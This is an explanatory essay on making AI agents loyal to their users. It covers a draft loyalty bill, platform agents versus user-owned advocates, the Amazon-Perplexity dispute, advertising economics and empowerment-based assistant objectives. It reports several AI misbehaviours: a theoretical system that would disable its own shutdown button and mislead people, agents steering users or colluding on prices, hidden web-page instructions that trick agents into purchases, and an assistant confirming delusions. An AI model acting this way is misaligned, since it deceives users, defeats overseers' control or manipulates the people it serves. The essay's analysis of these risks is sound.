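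Goodman also worries that the registration requirement in particular may depend too much on the FTC being independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An administration could therefore threaten to remove a company it disliked from the register, or ignore violations by one it favoured. Letting state governments and groups of users sue for secret profits would reduce this risk, because enforcement would no longer depend on a single agency.

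### Users who want to harm others

A duty of loyalty does not normally require an agent to break the law. A lawyer must refuse to help a client commit fraud, for example. The June draft is less clear because it forbids an AI agent from acting against its user's directions and makes no exception for unlawful ones. Platforms could still exclude AI agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud or malicious activity. A court would almost certainly not interpret the draft as creating a duty to commit crimes, but Congress could easily add an exception.

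Lawful requests can be harder to judge. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks what implicit limits apply. Or suppose an AI agent reserves tables at five restaurants for Saturday night so that its user can choose at the last minute, and then cancels four. The agent has served its user well, but if a million others did the same, restaurants would demand deposits from everyone. Kolt also warns that AI agents working for competing sellers may learn to collude on prices. Each agent would be loyal to its own principal, but customers would pay more.

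Defenders of the duty can rightly reply that it determines whose interests an agent serves, while other laws limit what the agent may do to serve them. A human agent's duty to a client has never replaced the laws on fraud or competition. But those laws were written for people, who act slowly and often hesitate to be a nuisance. Loyal AI agents will much more often do things those laws fail to cover, so lawmakers who adopt a duty of loyalty will also need something like Kolt's principle of inclusivity.

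### Services paid for by advertising

PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report that some technology companies object to outside AI agents because they fear losing advertising revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. The draft would stop an AI agent from using its user's data to target advertisements, though it does not ban advertising itself. Nobody can waive the duties, so even a well-informed user who wanted to exchange data for a free service could not.

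This could hurt people with little money. A user who books one flight a year and loses $60 to steering is still better off than one who pays $120 a year for a loyal AI agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues' version of the data rule, which allows other uses of data with informed consent, would preserve the free service, but it would also bring back the problem of users consenting without reading the terms.

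The duty could, however, make paid services easier to sell. Users have little reason to pay a fee for loyal advice if the operator can also secretly take a commission. A serious legal penalty for secret commissions would give them more reason to trust the operator and pay. The draft lets companies charge users for their AI agents, and a fee for each booking would suit an occasional traveller better than a subscription.

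Sellers would also look for other ways to reach customers. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to try to influence AI agents directly, such as by rewriting their web pages to appeal to software. Some may hide instructions in those pages to trick an agent into making an unauthorised purchase. A duty of loyalty binds the company that offers the agent but not the seller whose page it reads, so the company's duty of care would have to include protecting the agent from such tricks.

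## Who owns the AI agent: platforms, users and competition

A duty of loyalty leaves companies in control of AI agents and is meant to make those companies serve users' interests. Some researchers would rather change who controls the agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents from agent advocates. Platform companies such as Amazon and Google run the services through which people deal with sellers and with each other. They control platform agents and design them to serve the companies' own interests. An agent advocate serves only its user, and might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Most real AI agents will fall between the two, but Kapoor and colleagues expect them to be closer to platform agents unless somebody intervenes.

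### Three questions about any intermediary

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether an intermediary represents one side, as a lawyer does, or goes between the two, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests it advances and how far it determines what the two sides can do. They describe today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely set the terms on which others deal. For example, eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details, so that they cannot trade elsewhere. An AI agent that takes an airline's commission is also a go-between, but its user is likely to mistake it for a representative.

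They expect platform agents to make four existing problems worse. The first is surveillance. Targeted advertising mostly fails, as its very low click rates show, but an AI agent that has handled someone's affairs for years could tailor its influence to that person. Second, platforms would gain more control over markets. An Airbnb guest can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but people who leave their shopping to a platform agent will have fewer chances to look around for themselves. Third, an agent that reads the web for its user decides what the user hears about and in what tone. Fourth, platforms could use the guardrails that stop a model from helping with crimes to enforce their own rules before the user has done anything.

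These were forecasts, made when AI agents were much weaker. The experiments with sponsored flights support the forecast about markets, because most models favoured the operator's partner. The forecast about surveillance assumes that detailed knowledge of a person makes influence much stronger, which is plausible but harder to establish.

### What agent advocates would need

One of the three conditions Kapoor and colleagues set is access to capable models and computing power that platforms do not own. A small company could build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but would then depend on that developer not changing its strategy. Models with openly available weights are safer to build on, though their licences may forbid uses that hurt the developer's business, and Chinese models must comply with their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public models.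 They also want funding for affordable computing, because they doubt that a good enough model will run on a personal device for some time.

The second condition is open standards. Each AI agent would carry credentials stating what it can do and which person or company answers for it. Shared protocols would let agents from different companies communicate. Clearing houses, similar to the systems behind card payments, would check transactions for fraud and collusion and offer redress when something went wrong. Kapoor and colleagues think clearing houses would not become new platforms, because each would do only one job. This seems optimistic, since a company that does one job everyone needs can still charge a great deal for it.

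The third is market regulation. Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking AI agents on the pages people use, and perhaps require platforms to offer a direct connection for authorised software. They could also apply existing data portability rules to AI agents, so that users could take their data to another provider.

### Objections to agent advocates

One objection is that platform agents may never matter much, because they could stay unreliable, other companies could shut them out, or people could be happy with them. The first reason no longer holds. Meta released Muse, an AI assistant that shops on other companies' websites, on 8 September 2026. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by the time Meta reported its third-quarter results, according to Xataka's *Amazon está negociando con Meta abrirle la puerta a Muse*. Kapoor and colleagues respond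 to the objection as a whole by arguing that even some of the risks would justify promoting advocates. Their response does not address convenience. Platform companies have more data, engineers and security staff, so a user who knows about the conflict of interest may still reasonably prefer their product.

The objection that advocates are not feasible has a technical side and a commercial side. The technical problem is that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will be loyal. The commercial problem is more troubling, because a company that sells advocates also wants profits and could turn them into platform agents once it has enough users. Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI agents can get around the advantage platforms gain from having many users, and that a small company can build one without anybody's cooperation. This explains how an advocate might get started but not why it would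 stay loyal. Their first condition is a better answer, because if the model is open and the user's records are portable, the user can move to another company that runs the same software.

Critics might also say that advocates do nothing about criminal misuse, collusion between AI agents or lost jobs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but argue that with suitable safety rules advocates would be a Pareto improvement on the default: some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue and users who rely on the free services it supports might lose out too. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe an economy of independent AI agents as riskier than a centralised one.

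### How memory raises the cost of leaving

A user who can leave easily has less need to trust the company. Suppose a traveller books ten flights a year, and a rival service would book them just as well without steering. If switching takes $30 worth of time, the traveller recovers that within a year once steering costs more than $3 a booking. A company that wants to keep this customer has to keep the cost of steering below $3 a booking.

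Two years later, the assistant has a record of which airlines the traveller uses, which airports they avoid and when they will pay for a better seat. Teaching a rival the same things might take $200 worth of time and mistakes. The operator can now take almost $20 a booking before switching becomes worthwhile for the traveller, and it gained this power simply by providing a good service. Kapoor and colleagues predict that memory will lock users in more firmly than any website could. They note that ChatGPT can already refer to a user's past conversations and that Google's Gemini can draw on search history.

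Stocker and Lehr expect AI agents that buy on people's behalf to find better offers and switch between platforms, provided they can get the necessary information. A shop could then lose a customer over a price difference that no human would have bothered to look for. People may therefore find it easier to leave any airline or shop, but become more dependent on the company whose agent compares the offers.

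Portability rules would reduce this dependence without removing it. Users can easily transfer a list of preferences, but what a model has inferred from thousands of conversations may be hard to write down. Moving the records also gives a second company intimate details of the user's life. An operator might respond to better portability by hiding its commissions more carefully, so that users see no reason to leave.

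### Who pays for the AI agent, and who gains from advertising

How a company earns its money affects what it gains from steering users. A company funded by subscriptions has to keep users paying, but earns nothing extra when they choose a more expensive flight. Xataka reports that Meta plans to charge shops a commission on each sale Muse helps to close, and the average purchase through Muse exceeds $200. Even if every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would earn more from sales of more expensive goods.

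Many AI companies combine subscriptions with advertising. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a company with no competitors that offers several plans and chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Users differ only in how much they value quality, which the company cannot observe. Higher quality costs more to provide, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Advertising reduces the quality that users experience, for instance because a sponsored comparison favours a less suitable product or because users withhold information that advertisers might exploit. A user's gain from a plan is

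gain = value placed on quality × quality × (1 − δ × advertising) − price

where advertising runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of quality lost when advertising is at its maximum. The company's advertising revenue from that user is

revenue = λ × quality × advertising + r × (advertising − advertising² ÷ 2)

The first term rises with quality because a better AI system can match advertisements to users more accurately, and λ measures the strength of this effect. The second term is the advertising revenue that does not depend on quality, and r sets its size.

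A company that sells cheap and expensive plans has a reason to keep the quality of the cheap ones low, because otherwise customers who would pay for the expensive plans would switch. In the main version of the model, a company that sells only subscriptions therefore provides no useful service to the half of users who value quality least. Advertising makes it profitable to serve some of these users. The table applies Ji and colleagues' formulas to one of the settings they plot (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15).

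| Users, from those who value quality least | Subscriptions only | With advertising as well | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | None |
| Next 42% | Nothing useful, or a modest plan | A better model with full advertising | Gain |
| Next 18% | A good plan without advertising | A worse model with some advertising | Lose |
| Top 15% | The best plans, without advertising | The same plans at higher prices | Lose |

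Users at the top never see an advertisement, but they still lose because the plans just below theirs have become worse. They are less tempted to switch down, so the company can charge them more. If the keenest user values the best service at $40 a month, its price rises from $30 to $31.50. A user in the middle of the ranking, who previously got nothing, gains 40 cents. In this setting, users' total losses are more than twice their total gains, although Ji and colleagues prove that the company's extra profit exceeds the net loss.

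Users are sometimes better off with limited advertising than with a ban. In another setting, where full advertising destroys 90% of quality, users do best when a regulator caps advertising at about 78% of the maximum. Their combined gain is then about 18% higher than under a ban and 55% higher than with no limit. But where some users get nothing useful even with advertising, setting the cap slightly below the maximum makes users worse off overall, because the company stops serving a few more of them.

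The results may be more favorable to advertising than real markets would be, because the model assumes that dissatisfied users have no rival service to switch to and that users know how much advertising harms the service. In experiments, people often failed to notice advertisements in a chatbot's answers. Someone who mistakes a sponsored answer for an impartial one will overvalue the cheap plan and may be worse off for choosing it. The model still explains why an AI agent's business model matters to people who pay to avoid advertising as well as to those who see it.

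### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's AI agent

An agent advocate is of little use if online shops can block it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the main test so far of whether they can. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

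Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity let its assistant in anyway, without the label in its browser's messages that Amazon could have used to identify and block an AI agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A federal judge in California temporarily banned the assistant from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban and then overturned it on 4 August.

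The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's access. Amazon cited a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts, but the judges in that case had assumed, without examining the question, that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

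Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would spoil its customers' shopping experience. Smith found this weak, in part because customers had chosen to use the assistant and might not blame Amazon. If the assistant overpays, the customer has a complaint against Perplexity, and it would be odd to let Amazon enforce it.

The reasoning helps users get access for their AI agents, but could hurt those users later. If the assistant is merely the user's tool, Perplexity can try to argue that the user is also responsible for its mistakes. Smith limited the decision to access under the two hacking laws on the facts presented, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of lawsuit. According to a footnote, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

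Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September for breaching its conditions of use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

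Part of the amended case is now moving forward. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had removed some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August decision rested on evidence that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so Amazon would have a stronger case if it could prove that they did. No court has yet decided whether a shop may use its terms of service to exclude every customer's AI agent.

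### What Amazon stands to lose

Amazon's stated reasons do not involve advertising. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, and that Amazon was never told Muse would use the store. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also compares Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

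The comparison with delivery apps fits some AI agents better than others. A delivery app recruits its own customers and takes a cut of the restaurant's sales. Meta intends to do much the same with Muse, so Amazon can fairly expect a say in the terms. An AI agent that earns nothing from the sale is more like a friend who does someone's shopping, and few people would think a supermarket should be allowed to turn that friend away for ignoring its displays.

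Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts the company's expected advertising sales this year at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay for a better position in search results. Perplexity has called the lawsuit an attempt to exclude software that has no "eyeballs" for these advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon could place advertised products in its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. If a rule allowed only the shop's own AI agent, customers would be left with an adviser that works for the seller.

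Customers can shop elsewhere. Walmart, Best Buy and the shopping platform Shopify have welcomed outside agents, while eBay and the department store chain Kohl's have kept them out to varying degrees. If many people shopped through AI agents, Amazon would lose sales by refusing them. But as the largest shop, it can refuse them the longest, especially while few people shop this way.

The dispute also shows a problem with Kapoor and colleagues' second condition, that AI agents carry credentials because they must be identifiable to be governed. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives its developer a reason to disguise it. Credentials will work only if shops are not allowed to reject an agent that identifies itself just because it is an AI agent. Senator Warner's bill would give users a right against such rejections on the largest platforms, but without a law each shop decides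 whether to admit AI agents.

Amazon and Meta have been discussing Muse's return. Xataka, citing Fortune, reports that search results and advertising are the main obstacles, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wants a good "exchange of value" before admitting outside agents. Users have reason to be wary of such a deal, because if Amazon admits Muse on condition that it shows sponsored products, the companies will have settled their dispute in a way that makes the assistant less loyal to its users.

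### Whether ownership is enough

Perplexity and Meta both say they champion users' choice, though neither sells quite what Kapoor and colleagues mean by an advocate. Two Californians filed a proposed class action against Perplexity on 27 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even when they had turned off its access to their browsing history and had not opened the assistant. No court has ruled on this, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising. But software running on a person's own computer can evidently still send data to someone else.

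*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should own their AI agents outright and keep personal information on their devices, sharing only what a task requires. It argues that this would improve the service as well as protect privacy. A platform sees what people do in its own app, while a phone also holds their calendar, location and budget, all of which would help an agent rebook someone who has missed a flight. A phone maker could still exploit its control of the device. Two of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which sells phones and would benefit from the change.

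Full ownership would not fix an AI agent's own faults, such as choosing more expensive flights for users it infers are rich. But the owner could replace the model if another did better.

A loyal AI agent can also lose to a stronger one. Stocker and Lehr ask whose software will be better when buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate. They worry that individual bargaining could replace a uniform market price. Suppose a seller would accept $400 for a used laptop and a buyer would pay $600. Two equally good agents might settle on $500. If the seller's agent is better at judging how much the buyer will pay, the price might be $560, and the buyer pays $60 more even though their own agent is loyal.

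If the buyer rented a better model for $40 and the seller did the same, the price would return to where it was and each side would be $40 poorer. Stocker and Lehr describe such spending on bargaining position as a deadweight cost, and expect an arms race to favour those with more computing power, data and skill. A shop can spread the cost of a powerful model over a million sales, while a household may buy one laptop in five years. The advantage of a stronger model is also a reason not to run everything on a phone, if the models that fit on one are weaker than those in a data centre.

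Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their AI agents to deal only with agents of equal capability. That would require trustworthy credentials, and a buyer with a weak agent might find few sellers willing to use an equally weak one. Comparing published prices is probably a better defence. If three shops each advertise the same laptop at a fixed price, even a modest AI agent can find the cheapest, and a seller's skill at haggling matters much less. This works only if shops show everyone the same prices and let buyers' agents read them.

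## Increasing people's power as the AI system's objective

An AI agent that belongs to its user can still guess wrongly what the user wants, as when agents chose expensive flights for people they took to be rich. Some researchers therefore try to build assistants that do not need to guess. Such an assistant's objective is to increase what a person can bring about, and the person chooses what to do. Suppose a $500 flight and a $560 flight would both get a traveller to Lisbon on time. An assistant that shows both gives the traveller more to choose from than one that books the $560 seat, and it can do so without knowing the traveller's tastes.

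### Measuring what a person can bring about

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind of control and called it empowerment. It uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing tells an observer about another. A person's empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between their actions and the state of the world that results. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

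empowerment(s) = maximum over p(A | s) of I(A; S | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's next few actions, S is the state those actions lead to, and p(A | s) is the probability of each sequence of actions. The mutual information I is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S.

Someone in a hall with four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If two of the doors lead to the same room, the person can choose among only three rooms and has 1.58 bits. If a machine opens a door at random whatever the person does, the person could still end up in any of the rooms but has zero empowerment.

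Du and colleagues give an example of why maximising a person's empowerment might help an assistant. A robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal may guess B and open the wrong door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

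### Assistants that do not know the goal

Du and colleagues trained assistants with an ordinary reward for things such as avoiding collisions, plus a bonus proportional to the person's empowerment. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move them but could not see the goal.

When blocks surrounded the person on all four sides, the empowerment assistant got the person to the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements did equally well when it had only two candidate goals and one was right, and the person needed about half as many steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the real goal, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block,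 which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed there.

In the second test, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that shared the controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues had a program try ten random sequences of moves from each position and gave the copilot a bonus when the end points varied widely. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus.

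Players found parts of the game easier with the copilot, but their ratings of their own control were not reliably higher. The copilot steadied the craft partly by taking over some of the sideways steering. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft is stable and can still go almost anywhere.

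Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed what the assistant measures. Klyubin's definition considers the best use anyone could make of the available actions. Their "effective empowerment" considers how much influence a person's actions have given how that person really behaves:

effective empowerment = expected sum over time of γᵗ × I(person's action at time t; a later state | state at time t)

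The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to the distant future. To estimate the formula, the method learns to predict later states both with and without information about the person's latest action. The assistant's reward is how much that information improves the prediction, which measures the action's influence.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's reward and 5 with the 2020 method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant followed its partner's lead. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though finishing a different pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

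They also proved that enough effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, provided the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world and that people can eventually reach them all. Real goals are much more concentrated. Most travellers want to visit only a handful of places, so an assistant could add a thousand destinations to their options without helping them.

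### Writing the predictable parts

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models that help programmers. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. Typing routine code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so a programmer who leaves it to the assistant gives up little control.

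The training works in four steps:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that actually followed, one token at a time, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

If the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 50%, the combined probabilities after each token are 95%, 90%, 86% and 43%. With a threshold of 80%, and without anyone rating its suggestions, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

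Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with Google's Gemma-3-27B acting as the programmer. Gemma solved 17.6% of the problems with help from a small Llama model trained with Empower, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative assistant. The Empower assistant had trained on programs written by Gemma, the same model it later helped. Some of the weaker assistants had trained on the same programs, though, so this does not explain why it outperformed them.

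Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a Python problem, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would rather use Empower than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333. Participants accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, roughly 17 against 21, but had over a hundred fewer to reject. They may have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. That is a benefit, though a smaller one than greater power over the result, which the study did not measure.

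Ellis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could also automatically take actions that the user would predictably take anyway. But predictability is a poor guide to which decisions matter. A programmer's choice of variable names is hard to predict and rarely important. Nearly everyone clicks "accept" on a website's terms of use, so an AI agent built on this principle would accept them too, whatever rights the user gave up.

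### From one person's goals to a fair total

These methods serve one person at a time. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for a system that affects many people. They also object that Klyubin's measure has no clear connection to achieving goals and does not account for human error. They build their objective in stages.

A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. The person's capability, C, for a goal is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise,

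C now = γ × expected C one step later

This makes C the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal the person is sure to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. The probability depends on how the person would actually behave if they had that goal, including their mistakes.

The next stage combines all of a person's possible goals into their individual power, I:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

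Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. For example, an unreachable goal should add nothing, and power in unconnected parts of life should add up. Someone with 4 options at work and 8 at home has 32 combinations, and the logarithm turns this into 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The parameter ζ must exceed 1, which favours reliable options, and they suggest ζ = 2. With that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but if a coin toss decides between them, the person has log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.

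The third stage combines everyone's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. The table compares two populations of two people each, with ξ = 1 and every goal certain to be attainable.

| Population | First person | Second person | Total bits | Sum in the formula | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
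| Equal | 4 goals, 2 bits | 4 goals, 2 bits | 4 | ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 | 1 |
| Unequal | 16 goals, 4 bits | 1 goal, 0 bits | 4 | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |

Both populations have the same total number of bits, but P is much lower for the unequal one. Its P would stay below zero however many goals the first person gained, as long as the second had only one. More generally, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k other people who started with 1 bit each can make up for the loss when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects one person's last choice against gains to one other person when ξ = 1, and to 1,023 others when ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

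The last stage adds the future. In its simplest version,

L = −log₂ (expected sum over future steps of γᵗ × 2^(−P))

A period in which people have little power lowers L more than an equally large improvement raises it. The system favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham expect any such measure to miss some aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice those aspects.

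P also depends on how many people the formula counts. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, while two such people give a P of 1. This isn't a problem when the population is fixed, as in the paper. But if the sum covered only living people, a death could raise P, so anyone applying the formula would have to keep counting people who have died or correct for population size. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics will cause problems in large applications.

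### What such a system would do

The paper is theoretical, so its evidence about behaviour comes from small mathematical examples. In one, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the system asks for confirmation once before acting. In another, the system commits in advance to how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to follow social norms and, in most cases, to divide resources equally.

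Other predicted behavior is less desirable. The system might mislead people about each other's intentions if the false belief helped them cooperate. It would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it because destruction would permanently end its help. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power in the rest of their life with the system running and 90 without it. In that case, the system keeps even the pause button only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities.

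Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's measured power. There is good reason to think it is, because strengthening people, in the sense used earlier, includes leaving them able to quit or contest a service, and a user who cannot shut down a helpful system depends entirely on the system's own estimate of how helpful it is.

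### When people want fewer options

Power is not the same as welfare, and people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them. Andrea, who gave a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard, would likewise object if an assistant found her a spare key.

Learning something about people's goals would help. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it learns. The system would start by keeping every option open and gradually concentrate on the ones the person seems to care about. This brings back some of the guessing, but a wrong guess would do less damage because other goals would still have some weight.

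Designers also need to choose the list of possible goals carefully. If a travel service counts each of 200 fares as a separate goal, being able to choose any of them is worth 7.6 bits, while the choice between keeping and cancelling the service is worth only 1 bit. A system that used this list would give far more weight to the range of fares than to the user's freedom to leave, and the company that wrote the list could still claim to be empowering its customers. Heitzig and Potham recognise the risk that some goals will come in many more variations than others. They suggest, as one alternative, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

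### How the system models people

The objective also depends on an estimate of how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham show this with a system that decides how many options to put on a menu. The best number is roughly

(e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With ζ = 2, a β of 3 gives a menu of about 19 options, and a β of 1 gives about two. A system that underestimated its users' judgement could therefore hide most of what they were able to choose from, and would record this as an increase in their power.

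Heitzig and Potham present the formula as a way to avoid overwhelming people, since Klyubin's measure would favour as many options as possible. But the formula scores a menu of 19 options higher than a menu of five, even though the person in the example would pick the option they want only 53% of the time from 19 and 83% of the time from five. Many people would prefer the shorter menu. A higher ζ would make the formula favour shorter menus, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is worth to the user.

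### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. This can happen even if the assistant has no information that anyone else wants the rooms.

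Yang and colleagues tested this on small grids shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

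| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave clearly different results only for the more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, so it froze the bystander whenever the user was near. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Maximising empowerment was therefore safer for bystanders than inferring the user's goal, though still far from harmless.

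The percentages may overstate the harm. The study's definition includes any loss of influence, however small, and an assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes helps a bystander by accident. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. Failing to free someone is different from trapping them, and a user's assistant may have no duty to free a bystander. Freezing a bystander or standing on their goal is much harder to excuse.

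Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's empowerment to the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham's total would go further because it gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, who will often not be the person who paid for the assistant.

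### Disempowerment in real conversations

These experiments used grids, games and programming exercises. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Language models read and rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to see users' private data.

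Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Unlike Klyubin's definition, theirs does not depend on how many options the person has. Losing a skill does not count in itself either, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

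A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

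The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and said when to send them, and users returned to ask for the next one.

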